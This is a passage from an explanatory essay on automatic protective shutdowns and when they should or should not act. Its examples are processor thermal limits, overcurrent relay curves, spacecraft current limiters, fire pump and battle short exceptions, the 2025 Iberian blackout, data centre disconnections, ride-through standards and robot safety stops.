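Unlike SOHO's operators, who could switch off an accurate alarm, a computer's user cannot switch off the last stage of the processor's protection against heat. Users can sometimes change the operating system's temperature limits, but the processor also has its own protective circuits, which work without software.

### Slowing at 100 °C, stopping at 125 °C

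In the datasheet for its Core Series 3 processors, Intel (2026) describes a protection with several stages:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| A sensor on the chip reaches 100 °C | The processor lowers its clock frequency and voltage |
| Both are at their minimum, but the chip is still too hot | The clocks stop for three-quarters of the time |
| The temperature stays high | The processor can warn the software, so that it has a chance to shut down in an orderly way |
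| About 125 °C | The processor stops running programs and the computer turns off |

The first step saves a lot of heat for a modest loss of speed. The power a chip uses in switching its circuits is roughly:

*P = C × V² × f*

Here *C* is the capacitance of the circuits, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. If *V* and *f* both fall by 20%, the power falls to 0.8³, or about half, of its original level. Stopping the clocks slows the cores more. The clocks run for 8 microseconds in every 32, so at the lowest listed frequency, 0.4 GHz, the cores average 0.1 GHz, a fifteenth of the main cores' base speed.

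Intel expects a well-cooled computer to need these measures so briefly that the effect on performance is too small to measure. With poor cooling, the processor may spend long periods at its limit, which can shorten its life. In extreme cases, even constant slowing may not cool it enough. Computer makers can also wire the voltage regulator, which powers the processor, to slow the processor when the regulator overheats.

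Software has little influence over these protections. If the operating system requests a higher speed while the chip is too hot, the processor defers the request until the chip cools. A computer maker can lower the temperature at which slowing begins but can't raise it above the factory limit, because the processor subtracts the maker's setting from that limit.

Only the warning stage depends on software, and it may fail. According to Intel, the processor might not be able to run programs between the warning and the final cut-off, so a program that waits for the warning to save its data may be too late. Intel says the final stage turns the system off "unconditionally".

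Intel sets the cut-off well above normal operating temperatures so that ordinary use never reaches it, because a false alarm could destroy someone's work. The high limit also lets the processor shut down at once, which matters because a long delay could destroy the chip. A monitor with a tighter limit would have to wait to confirm that the high reading persisted.

Intel's engineers chose to protect the processor even if unsaved work was lost. *Power and Thermal Management*, part of an older Intel manual, traces the automatic cut-off to the P6 family of processors, which the company launched in 1995. The cut-off was always enabled, and it halted the processor until the next reset. The sensor that triggers slowing came later, with chips such as the Pentium 4. Putting the hardware first is easy to defend, because a processor that burned out would usually lose the unsaved work too.

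A person can also force the computer off. By default, holding the power button for more than four seconds puts it in the same off state as extreme heat does, and neither shutdown depends on software.

### Larger currents, shorter waits

A wire also heats up when it carries too much current. The heat it produces each second is:

*P = I² × R*

Here *I* is the current and *R* is the wire's resistance. Doubling the current produces four times the heat, and multiplying it by five produces 25 times the heat. Over short periods, when little heat escapes, a wire that could survive 25 seconds at twice its normal current would survive only about 4 seconds at five times its normal current.

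A device that cut the power at the first sign of excess would be a nuisance, because many motors draw several times their normal current for a few seconds as they start. The persistence therefore has to depend on the size of the overload. On larger circuits, a protection relay measures the current, works out how long to wait, and then orders a circuit breaker to open. For the most common type of relay curve, called standard inverse, the waiting time in seconds is:

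*t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)*

The relay starts timing when the measured current, *I*, exceeds the current setting, *Is*. The time multiplier setting, *TMS*, stretches or shortens the whole curve. The numbers 0.14 and 0.02 give the curve its shape, and the international electrical standard from the IEC (2009) lists such constants in a binding annex.

With *TMS* = 1 and a current twice the setting:

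*t = 0.14 / (2^0.02 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.01396 ≈ 10.0 seconds*

At five times the setting:

*t = 0.14 / (5^0.02 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.03271 ≈ 4.3 seconds*

As the current falls towards *Is*, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit, so the relay never trips at its set current. Because the exponent is small, the formula is close to *t* = 7 / ln(*I/Is*), and the wait shortens rather slowly as the current rises.

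At higher currents the relay trips sooner, but not by enough to offset the faster heating. If a wire's heating at the set current is 1 unit a second, it takes in about 40 units before the relay trips at twice that current (4 units a second for 10.0 seconds), and about 107 units at five times that current (25 units a second for 4.3 seconds). An engineer who checked only the smaller overload might leave the wire unprotected against the larger one.

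Relays therefore offer steeper curves as well. Schneider Electric's *Appendix D IEC255 Inverse Time Tables*, from the manual of a relay manufacturer, and TestGuy's *Inverse Time Overcurrent Relays and Curves Explained* both give the formulas, which produce these times for *TMS* = 1:

| Curve | Formula, with *x = I/Is* | Twice the setting | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse | 0.14 / (*x*^0.02 − 1) | 10.0 s | 4.3 s | 3.0 s |
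| Very inverse | 13.5 / (*x* − 1) | 13.5 s | 3.4 s | 1.5 s |
| Extremely inverse | 80 / (*x*² − 1) | 26.7 s | 3.3 s | 0.8 s |

The extremely inverse curve follows the heating most closely. Its waiting time multiplied by the extra heating, *x*² − 1, is always 80.

The time multiplier lets relays on the same line trip at different times. Suppose a short circuit sends five times the set current through a relay near the damage and another closer to the power station. If the near relay has a *TMS* of 0.5 and the far one has a *TMS* of 1, they would trip after 2.1 and 4.3 seconds respectively. The near relay clears the fault first, and everyone on the other branches keeps their power. This arrangement, called selective coordination, suits damage in one place rather than a disturbance that trips many devices together.

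A standards committee defined the curves, and an engineer chooses the curve and the two settings for each relay. A relay cannot detect what the current is used for, so it will cut off a hospital under the same conditions as a fountain unless their relays are set differently.

### Who turns the power back on

A fuse protects a circuit by melting, so someone has to replace it. A circuit breaker opens a pair of contacts and latches them apart until someone resets it.

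An automatic reset would be convenient but risky. Once a simple breaker opens the circuit, the current is zero whether or not the problem remains, so the breaker can no longer use the current to detect it. The breaker could test the circuit by switching the power back on, but if a cable's insulation had failed, this could start a fire or electrocute someone.

American workplace rules prohibit anyone from manually restoring power after a trip until someone has determined that it is safe, according to an interpretation letter from the federal workplace safety agency (OSHA, 2001). They also prohibit repeatedly resetting a breaker or replacing fuses to see whether the next attempt works. Nobody has to examine the wiring if the circuit's design shows that an overload, rather than a fault, caused the trip. An overload is too much demand on a healthy circuit, such as three heaters on one socket.

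With nobody on board to reset a breaker, many missions use latching current limiters, electronic switches that operators can turn back on by radio. ECSS's *Electrical design and interface requirements for power supply* (2016), a European space standard, specifies how they behave. A limiter for loads of up to 1 amp, on a 28-volt supply, first holds an excessive current to between 1.1 and 1.4 amps. If the overload lasts, it switches off after 10 to 20 milliseconds. A 10-amp limiter has to switch off within 3 milliseconds. The limiter can wait before switching off only because it is already holding the current down, and it heats up while it does so.

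The standard does not cover spacecraft that rely on fuses, which cannot be restored once blown. According to the standard, these spacecraft include most communications satellites in geostationary orbit.

Even a limiter that operators can reset would be a poor choice for the radio receiver. If it tripped and stayed off, the receiver would have no power to receive the command to turn it back on. The standard therefore describes a retriggerable limiter, which starts switched on and, after a trip, switches back on after a set interval. If the overload remains, it trips again, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

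Spirit's restarts on Mars also repeated without fixing their cause, and they nearly drained its batteries. ECSS addresses this danger by requiring the limiter to withstand repeated overloads without exceeding the safe working limits of its parts. For a receiver, an occasional useless retry does less harm than staying off after a fault that might have cleared.

Operators can disable the retries. For essential equipment such as the receiver and the command decoder, ECSS allows only people on the ground to do this, not the spacecraft's own fault protection, so that an automatic response can't cut off the link through which people could correct it.

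### Pumps that may burn out

All these devices protect equipment that is considered worth saving. Fire pumps, which boost the water pressure in a building's sprinklers and hoses, are an exception. EC&M's *NEC Requirements for Fire Pumps*, an article for electricians, explains that such a pump exists to protect people and property and "can be sacrificed if necessary". Fire pump motors don't have the overload protection that other motors have.

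The rule is in the National Electrical Code, or NEC, which many American states and cities adopt as law. As EC&M points out, the code usually aims to shut equipment down before its wires overheat, and the article on fire pumps departs from this. NFPA's *Working Draft of NEC Code-Making Panel 13 Meeting Output* (2024) contains the wording that the National Fire Protection Association prepared for the 2026 edition, marked as subject to revision. It sets these requirements for the devices that could cut a pump's main supply:

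- They must be able to carry the locked-rotor current of the largest pump motor indefinitely, along with the normal current of the other pumps and accessories. Locked-rotor current is what a motor draws when it has power but cannot turn.
- The protective assembly must not open within 2 minutes at six times the motor's full-load current, or within 10 minutes at three times.
- It must not open because of the surge when a pump restarts, which the draft puts at 24 times the full-load current.
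- Nobody may be able to adjust a circuit breaker's trip point on site.

According to Schneider Electric's *How do you size overcurrent protection for a fire pump*, the locked-rotor current is typically about six times the full-load current. At that current the motor's windings produce 36 times their normal heat. A relay on the standard inverse curve, set to the full-load current with *TMS* = 1, would cut the power after 3.8 seconds. At three times the full-load current it would take 6.3 seconds, compared with at least 10 minutes under the fire pump rule.

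The wiring may overheat too. EC&M's *Power to the Pump* gives the minimum size for a single pump's wires as 125% of the motor's full-load current. If the pump jammed, wires of that size would produce about 23 times the heat that they do at their rating:

*(600 / 125)² ≈ 23*

This is deliberate. IAEI Magazine's *Changes to Fire Pump Requirements* describes a sentence added to the code to clarify that only the protective devices, not the wires, must carry the locked-rotor current indefinitely.

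Protection against short circuits remains. This fits the purpose of the rule, since a pump with a short circuit in its supply would probably not pump much water, and the short could start another fire.

The rule strongly favors keeping the pump running for the same reason that spacecraft engineers are reluctant to let an alarm stop an orbit-insertion burn. Running a faulty fire pump costs roughly the price of the pump and its wiring, while stopping it during a fire may let the fire destroy a building and kill the people in it. A better sensor would not change the rule, because the pump should keep running even if everyone agrees that it is about to burn out.

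It is unclear when the rule began, but *fire pump*, a post by GerryB on an electricians' forum, quotes a 1993 copy of the code that already required protection for fire pump supplies to carry locked-rotor current indefinitely. The time limits for protective assemblies are the same in the 2020 edition, according to EC&M's *Fire Pump Systems*. The 2024 draft refers to the association's separate fire pump standard, whose latest edition is NFPA's *Standard for the Installation of Stationary Pumps for Fire Protection* (2025).

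Committees therefore put the safety of the building's occupants ahead of the pump's long before any fire, much as Asimov's laws put people first and the robot's own existence last. They also banned adjustable trip points, which kept anyone on site from quietly reversing that priority, perhaps to save an expensive motor.

The same draft normally requires a generator to have a device that disconnects it when it is overloaded. If the local authority in charge judges that a generator is vital and should "operate to failure" to prevent a greater danger to people, the overload sensor may sound an alarm instead. Authorised staff must supervise the alarm, so that they know about the overload and can decide whether the danger to people has passed before the generator fails.

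### Battle short

A permanent rule suits a fire pump because it has one job. Military equipment is used for training or kept on standby most of the time, when burning out a computer would be a waste, but a shutdown in combat might get people killed. Some equipment therefore has a "battle short" switch, which bypasses protective shutdowns while it is on.

The U.S. Navy's *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, from a training manual, describes the switch that keeps the power on in shipboard computers even when a failed part or poor cooling has made them too hot. According to the manual, this is usually necessary only in battle. Some of the computers have a horn to warn the crew that they are overheating.

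The switch does not always remove every protection. The U.S. Army's *TM 9-6115-669-13&P*, a manual for a generator that powers a radar system, lists the faults separately:

| The generator keeps running despite | The generator still shuts down for |
|---|---|
| Low oil pressure | Frequency too high or too low |
| Overheating of the oil, cylinder head or generator | Overload |
| Voltage too high or too low | A fault in the direction or reserve of power |
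| A battery-charging fault | |

The radar's needs alone don't easily explain the split. Power at the wrong frequency may be useless to the radar, but so may power at the wrong voltage, which the generator tolerates in this mode. The radar's needs better explain how the generator handles overheating and low oil pressure, which mainly threaten the generator itself, because a damaged generator may keep supplying power long enough to matter. The manual includes a caution about generator damage with the list.

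Another U.S. Army manual, *TM 9-6115-641-24*, lists a protective cover among the parts of the battle short switch, which makes the switch hard to use by accident. On the generator in *TM 9-6115-668-13*, people can turn on battle short at the control cabinet or from the radar system's control station, and a light shows when it is active. Without the light, a crew might leave the generator unprotected after the fighting ended and lose it to a minor oil leak.

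The designers decided in advance which shutdowns the switch could bypass, and the crew decide when the task is worth more than the machine. New Horizons' team made a similar choice before the Pluto flyby, but they knew the date and had years to plan. A crew under attack may have only seconds to decide, so the designers gave them a single switch.

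## Power plants and data centres that disconnect to save themselves

When a power plant disconnects to protect itself, it changes conditions for every other plant on the grid, whereas a processor that shuts down at 125 °C usually inconveniences only its user. On 28 April 2025 a series of disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal in about 90 seconds. Some of the plants that disconnected should have stayed connected under the rules.

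### Why a plant leaves the grid

Generators across most of Europe spin in step, producing alternating current at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz). If people use more power than the plants supply, the extra energy comes from the spinning rotors, so they slow down and the frequency falls. At the wrong speed, a turbine's blades can vibrate until they crack. High voltage can break down insulation or destroy a solar plant's electronics, and low voltage can make equipment draw more current and overheat. Plants therefore monitor frequency and voltage, and disconnect if either stays outside its limits for too long.

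A plant that disconnects because the frequency is low makes the shortage worse, so the frequency falls further for the plants that remain. The effect on voltage is harder to see. It depends on reactive power, which Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, describes as energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its coils and capacitors without doing any useful work. Coils absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, while capacitors supply it and raise the voltage. A transmission line does both, and the net amount it supplies is roughly:

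*Q = aV² − bI²*

Here *V* is the voltage, *I* is the current, and *a* and *b* depend on the line. When a plant disconnects, its lines carry less current, so they absorb less reactive power and the voltage rises.

Spain's wind and solar plants also absorbed reactive power, generally in a fixed proportion to their output. When a plant disconnected, the voltage therefore rose for two reasons. Less power flowed through the lines, and the plant stopped absorbing reactive power. This brought neighbouring plants closer to their own voltage limits.

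### Ninety seconds in Spain

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the first of its kind.

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid twice began to swing. Operators stopped the swings by reconnecting power lines and reducing exports to France. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, when the voltage dipped during the swings, operators had also disconnected some reactors, large coils that lower the voltage. They had to reconnect these by hand. At 12:32 the swings had stopped, and the voltage on the 400 kV grid was below 420 kV.

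The sequence below combines Bialek's account with ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings:

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output | About 500 MW |
| Same period | Smaller wind and solar plants drop out for unknown reasons | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage and cuts off the plants behind it | 355 MW |
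| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Further losses as the voltage climbs |
| 12:33:20–12:33:21 | The link to Morocco trips, then the alternating-current lines to France | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France trips and the grid collapses | |

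In the first minute, demand on local networks also rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels had switched off and houses were drawing power from the grid instead.

The transformer near Granada had been drawing reactive power from the grid as well as carrying useful power. *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025), a presentation by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, lists 165 megavars (the unit of reactive power) beside the 355 MW. Losing that absorption raised the voltage in a single step.

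By 12:33:18 Spain had lost more than 2.5 GW, about a tenth of its demand. As frequency fell, Spain and Portugal's last defence, load shedding, started automatically. It cuts off some customers so that the remaining plants can supply the rest. It worked as intended, but its designers had planned for a shortage of power, not excess voltage. The customers' equipment had been absorbing reactive power, so cutting them off raised the voltage further. Bialek adds that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid.

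Spain's nuclear plants disconnected because of the low frequency, according to the country's nuclear safety regulator, CSN (2026). Portugal requires wind and solar plants above 1 MW to help control the voltage, and none of its plants had tripped by 12:33:18. Portugal still lost power because its grid was connected to Spain's. Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

When the Spanish and Portuguese grids fell out of step with the rest of Europe's, automatic protection devices opened the lines to France, which kept the disturbance from spreading.

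### Plants that disconnected too soon

Spanish rules required plants to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Bialek notes that the transmission voltage stayed below 435 kV until 12:33:18, by which time more than 2 GW had tripped. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives one possible exception, a reading of 435.4 kV at the first Badajoz trip, though the loss of the plants may already have raised the voltage.

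The panel found that some plants had set their overvoltage limits lower than the rules allowed. Others tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, at least ten trips broke the requirements, and some plants had measured the voltage away from their grid connection. Red Eléctrica (2026) counts at least nine incorrect disconnections and points out that operators plan only for the loss of any one component.

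When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV, but its protection was measuring the 220 kV side, where the plants were connected. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute, explains that fast changes on the 400 kV side caused excessive voltage on the 220 kV side of shared substations like this one.

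The panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips between 12:33:17 and 12:33:18, so not all of them can be classified as correct or incorrect. Even correctly set plants had little margin, because Spain allowed its grid to reach 435 kV, the voltage at which some plants could disconnect. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV grids between 380 and 420 kV.

Red Eléctrica reads the final report as clearing it of blame, and stresses the incorrect trips and the conventional power stations that absorbed less reactive power than they should have. EPRI, which did its review for the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, puts more weight on the grid's long record of high voltages. It also notes that fewer power stations were scheduled to control the voltage that day than on any other day recorded in 2025. All three companies have an interest in who is blamed. The panel found no single cause, though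 its simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Spain's energy and competition regulator opened investigations of Red Eléctrica and the large power companies in April 2026, and Bialek reported in August that the results were still unknown.

The panel's recommendations deal with both the plants and the grid around them:

- Grid operators should check plants' protection settings and investigate every unexpected trip, even on days when nothing else goes wrong.
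- New rules should require small solar systems to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage.
- Plants should adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, instead of keeping it in proportion to their output.
- Reactors should switch on automatically, and Spain should keep its 400 kV grid within the European range.
- Emergency plans should respond to fast rises in voltage as well as to low frequency.

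These recommendations are voluntary. Spain had already started authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025. The danger extends beyond Spain, since North Macedonia had a blackout three weeks after the Iberian one. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes it to running the grid above 420 kV, which tripped every transformer between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks.

### Data centres leave together

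Large users of electricity can also disconnect to protect themselves. The grid then has too much generation, so its frequency and voltage both rise.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a 230 kV power line in Virginia. The line's protection system disconnected it, then tried three times from each end to reconnect it in case the fault had been temporary. The fault was permanent, so each attempt could cause another dip in voltage. *Incident Review*, published in January 2025 by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, lists six dips in 82 seconds. During the dips, the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

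| Dip | Time after the first | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 42 ms |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 66 ms |
| 3 | 15.9 s | 58 ms |
| 4 | 21.3 s | 50 ms |
| 5 | 76.2 s | 66 ms |
| 6 | 81.7 s | 59 ms |

The dips lasted about a third of a second in total. Data centres switched themselves to backup power, which took about 1,500 MW of demand off the grid. None of the power company's equipment had disconnected them.

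Most data centres have batteries that take over within a fraction of a second and return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. Some instead use a heavy flywheel, which supplies power while a diesel engine starts. Someone usually has to switch these data centres back to the grid by hand.

Many of the sites also counted dips. Typically, a data centre that detected three within a minute switched to backup power and stayed there until someone switched it back. NERC (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out". The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then disconnected from the grid and did not return for hours.

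Three-strike counters on spacecraft reduce false alarms, but the data centres' counters disconnected them from the grid for several hours after three dips that the batteries could handle. The owners' reasoning was still understandable, because repeated dips may be the start of a longer outage and batteries run down.

The grid coped well this time. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz and settled in about four minutes. The voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitors. Power Magazine later pointed out that none of this appears as a problem in a data centre's own records. The computers kept running, so from the owner's point of view the protection had succeeded.

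A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, again in northern Virginia. According to PJM, which runs the grid there and in several other eastern states, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service at 7:56 a.m. and 2,970 MW of data-centre load moved to backup power. The loss of this load raised the grid voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The total load on PJM's grid fell by 3,779 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two disconnections. Operators reduced generation and rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes.

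The second wave is more worrying. The failed line set off the first group of data centres, which then set off the second, as the plants in Spain did to one another. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said of the data centres, "They should not disconnect from the grid."

### A legal limit on self-protection

Engineers fixed the triggers and responses of these protections in advance, and people could change the settings. But an override is little help when a grid collapses in 90 seconds, as Spain's operators found with the reactors they had to switch by hand.

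A ride-through rule sets a different kind of bound, by requiring equipment to stay connected during a disturbance of a stated size and length. It gives the owner's engineers a minimum persistence that they may exceed but not shorten. In the United States, the standard PRC-029-1, which federal regulators approved in July 2025, sets such limits for wind, solar and battery plants. For a solar plant, the curve has these steps:

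| Voltage, as a multiple of normal | The plant must stay connected for at least |
|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | No minimum |
| 1.10 to 1.20 | 1 second |
| 1.05 to 1.10 | 30 minutes |
| 0.90 to 1.05 | No time limit |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 6 seconds |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 3 seconds |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 1.2 seconds |
| Below 0.25 | 0.32 seconds |

A solar plant under this rule would have had to stay connected if it had been next to the Virginia data centres in July 2024. The dips took the voltage to between 0.25 and 0.40 of normal, and at that level the rule would not have permitted it to disconnect because of the voltage for at least 1.2 seconds. The longest dip lasted 0.066 seconds, and all six together lasted 0.341 seconds. The data centres had no such rule. A curve for them would also have to cover repeated dips, because the counters caused most of the lasting loss, rather than the depth or length of any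 one dip.

The owner of a plant has a reason to set tighter limits than the grid needs. As with an engine burn, the choice depends partly on what would be lost by stopping. A power plant's owner may lose a few minutes of sales, and a data centre with good batteries loses almost nothing, but everyone else on the grid shares the risk of a blackout. A ride-through rule makes owners choose settings as if they bore some of that risk themselves.

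The size of the risk depends on the other equipment. In a simplified model, the voltage has just reached the lowest of many plants' limits, and each plant that disconnects raises it by *d* kilovolts. If there are *k* plants for every kilovolt above that point, one trip leads to a total of:

*N = 1 / (1 − kd)*

With the invented values *d* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, the cascade ends after two plants. If *k* is instead four plants per kilovolt, *kd* is 2, so each trip causes two more and the formula no longer applies. The cascade then continues until it runs out of plants or something else stops it. Each plant's protection may be identical in both cases, so an engineer could not learn *k* by testing one plant.

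The panel's recommendations would reduce both numbers. Better voltage control makes *d* smaller, and ride-through rules move the plants' limits further from the grid's normal voltages, so fewer plants are close to tripping.

Some plants in Spain did not comply with their required settings. But the load shedding there met its requirements and still made the voltage worse, and the data centres in Virginia worked as their owners had designed them to. A protection that is safe for one machine can therefore be dangerous when thousands of machines have it. Its limits have to take account of the whole group, including how many machines will respond to the same event and how their responses will affect the rest.

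The curve still lets a plant disconnect when staying connected might destroy it. Forbidding plants to disconnect at all would be a mistake, because Spain needed undamaged plants to restore electricity. The American electrical code nearly forbids disconnection for fire pumps, but a fire pump is no longer needed once the fire is out.

### Rules for data centres

Wind and solar plants once caused the same problem in PJM's area, because their owners had set them to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC asked whether its mandatory standards should also cover large loads. NERC (2026) later reviewed cryptocurrency mines that reduce their demand when the voltage dips.

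On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for "computational loads", a category that includes data centres and cryptocurrency mines. NERC must submit the first of these by 31 December 2026. According to PJM, these first standards will not include minimum ride-through requirements for voltage or frequency, which it expects in 2027. Meanwhile, PJM is considering changes to its own connection requirements. Its executive director for system operations, David Souder, wants such requirements in place before a data centre connects.

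## Robots that stop before they collide

A data centre that switches to its batteries protects its own computers and passes some of the risk to everyone else on the grid. By contrast, a factory robot that stops when someone walks up to it mainly protects that person, because a collision could break the person's arm and barely scratch the robot. The robot's owner loses a few seconds of production.

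Protecting people and protecting the robot are different aims, although one mechanism can serve both. A joint that stops when it meets too much resistance protects both a worker's hand and the robot's gears. A Mars rover has no people around it, so steering around a rock protects only the rover. The two aims can also conflict, since braking hard at full speed protects a person in the robot's path but strains the gearbox.

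### The protective distance

Factories traditionally kept people safe by putting robots behind fences. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, also covers robots that share a space with people. One part covers the robot and the other covers the installation around it. In February 2025, ISO (2025) published new editions of both parts, which incorporate ISO/TS 15066, formerly a separate specification for collaborative robots. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, lists the types of collaboration as hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting.

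In speed and separation monitoring, sensors such as laser scanners measure how far away the nearest person is. The robot adjusts its speed to that distance and stops if the distance falls below a minimum, as InMotion's *Cobot Safety* explains. The minimum has to allow for all the movement that can happen before the robot is still:

*S = H × (R + B) + V × R + D + C + Z*

Here *H* is the person's speed and *V* is the robot's. *R* is the reaction time, from when the person comes too close to when the brakes start to work, and *B* is the braking time. *D* is the distance the robot covers while braking. *C* is the intrusion allowance, the distance a hand may reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. *Z* covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

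Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s straight towards a robot that is moving towards them at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then 0.3 seconds to brake at a constant rate. The allowance is 0.20 m and the uncertainty is 0.05 m.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The person's travel until the robot is still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| The robot's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
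| The robot's braking distance | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Intrusion allowance | | 0.20 |
| Position uncertainties | | 0.05 |
| Total | | 1.14 |

More than half of the total is the person's own walking. A robot that stops sooner therefore gains twice, because it travels less and the person has less time to approach. If the same robot always brakes at the same rate, the distance depends on its speed like this:

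| Robot's speed | Braking time | Protective distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.56 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.74 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.14 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.6 s | 2.17 m |

A robot that slows to 0.5 m/s as someone approaches can keep working when that person is 80 cm away, but at full speed it would have to stop much earlier.

If this robot waited another 0.1 seconds to confirm that a person was there, the two could move another 26 cm closer together, and the protective distance would grow to 1.40 m. A false alarm causes only a short pause, so it usually makes sense to stop on weak evidence.

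The formula does not include the robot's price or damage to it, so a cheap arm must keep the same distance as an expensive one with the same speed and brakes.

Even a correctly calculated protective distance won't prevent a collision if the equipment that applies it fails. Machinery standards rate safety controls by performance level, from *a* to *e*, according to how unlikely they are to fail dangerously. IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 edition puts very weak robots that pose no significant hazard in a separate class, which usually needs only level *b*. Most industrial robots are in the other class and face stricter requirements. The revision also added cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. An intruder who changed the protective distance could prevent the robot from stopping in time, even if its scanner was working.

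### Protective stops and emergency stops

When the scanner detects someone too close, the robot automatically makes a protective stop. It can keep its motors powered and keep its place in the task, and in some installations it resumes by itself once the person has left. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. Releasing the button must not restart the robot, so someone has to restart it deliberately. A summary of the standard's second part, iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, lists protective and emergency stops separately, along with the normal stop at the end of a job.

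A robot needs both an emergency stop button and a scanner because people and sensors fail in different ways. A worker may take a second to notice trouble and hit the button, and in that time an arm moving at 1.0 m/s travels a metre. But a scanner detects only what its designers set it up to detect, so it will not detect that the robot is welding the wrong part or that a cable has begun to smoke. A worker can press the button without knowing what has gone wrong.

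The emergency stop must override every other function of the robot in every operating mode, so a person pressing the button takes priority over any function that protects the machine. A manufacturer could not, for example, add a routine that delayed the stop to spare the gearbox.

Engineers also distinguish stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, a category 1 stop brakes the robot under control and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on. An emergency stop must end with the power off, so category 2 is not allowed. Losing power is harmless for an ordinary arm because its brakes clamp the joints when the current stops, which keeps the arm from falling on anyone.

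### Stopping on contact

Separation monitoring cannot help when a person and a robot must handle the same object. Power and force limiting allows contact between them but is designed to make it harmless. Speed matters most, because an arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. At 0.25 m/s, an arm has a sixteenth of the energy it has at 1.0 m/s.

The robot also has to detect the contact. Its software can calculate the torque, or turning force, that each joint should need to hold the arm up and move it as commanded. If the measured torque differs from this by more than a set limit, something outside the robot is probably pushing on it:

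*external torque = measured torque − expected torque*

A force *F* that pushes at right angles to the arm, at a distance *d* from the joint, adds a torque of *F × d*. For example, if the limit were 10 newton-metres, the joint would detect a push of 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, at half a metre, but at 10 cm the push would have to reach 100 newtons. A lower limit would detect weaker pushes, but an error in the software's estimate of the load in the gripper could then set off false alarms.

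A robot's reaction to a collision is called a contact reflex, by analogy with a hand pulling back from a hot stove. The simplest reflex is to stop, which works well if the arm has bumped into someone who can step away. But if the arm has pinned a hand against a table, stopping may keep the hand there. The robot can instead back off a little, or go slack so that its motors only hold up its own weight and the person can push it aside.

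A torque limit stops a robot arm whether it hits a hand or a steel post, because the limit can't distinguish between them. Stopping protects the worker in the first case and the robot's gears in the second, but the best response may differ. An arm that has hit a post can safely stay where it is until someone comes to look, while an arm pressing on a hand should release it immediately. If engineers can't be sure which the arm has hit, they should design it to release immediately.

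### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Brakes can't keep a two-legged humanoid robot upright, because it has to move its joints constantly to balance. If an emergency stop cuts the power, the robot falls.

A simple model treats the robot as a weight on a stiff leg. If the weight is at height *h* and the robot is leaning by a small angle *θ₀* when its balancing stops, the lean grows roughly as:

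*θ = θ₀ × cosh(t × √(g/h))*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time since the balancing stopped. With its weight 1 metre up and an initial lean of 1°, the robot passes 45° after about 1.4 seconds. If it is 1.7 metres tall, it can hit a person 1.7 metres away. This is well beyond the protective distance of 1.14 metres in the earlier example, which assumed that a stopped robot stays where it is.

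A humanoid could instead stop walking and keep balancing, or it could crouch and then switch off. Both need power and working sensors and software for at least another second or two. Like an airliner, a standing humanoid has to be fail-operational, because it has no harmless state until it is on the ground. An emergency stop that cuts the power at once may drop the robot on somebody, while one that lets it sit down first relies on software that may have caused the emergency.

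Staying balanced also protects both the robot and the people near it. Unusually, when a person orders the robot to stop, keeping it running for longer may be safer. Engineers still have to decide in advance how long the robot may take to stop and what it may do in that time.

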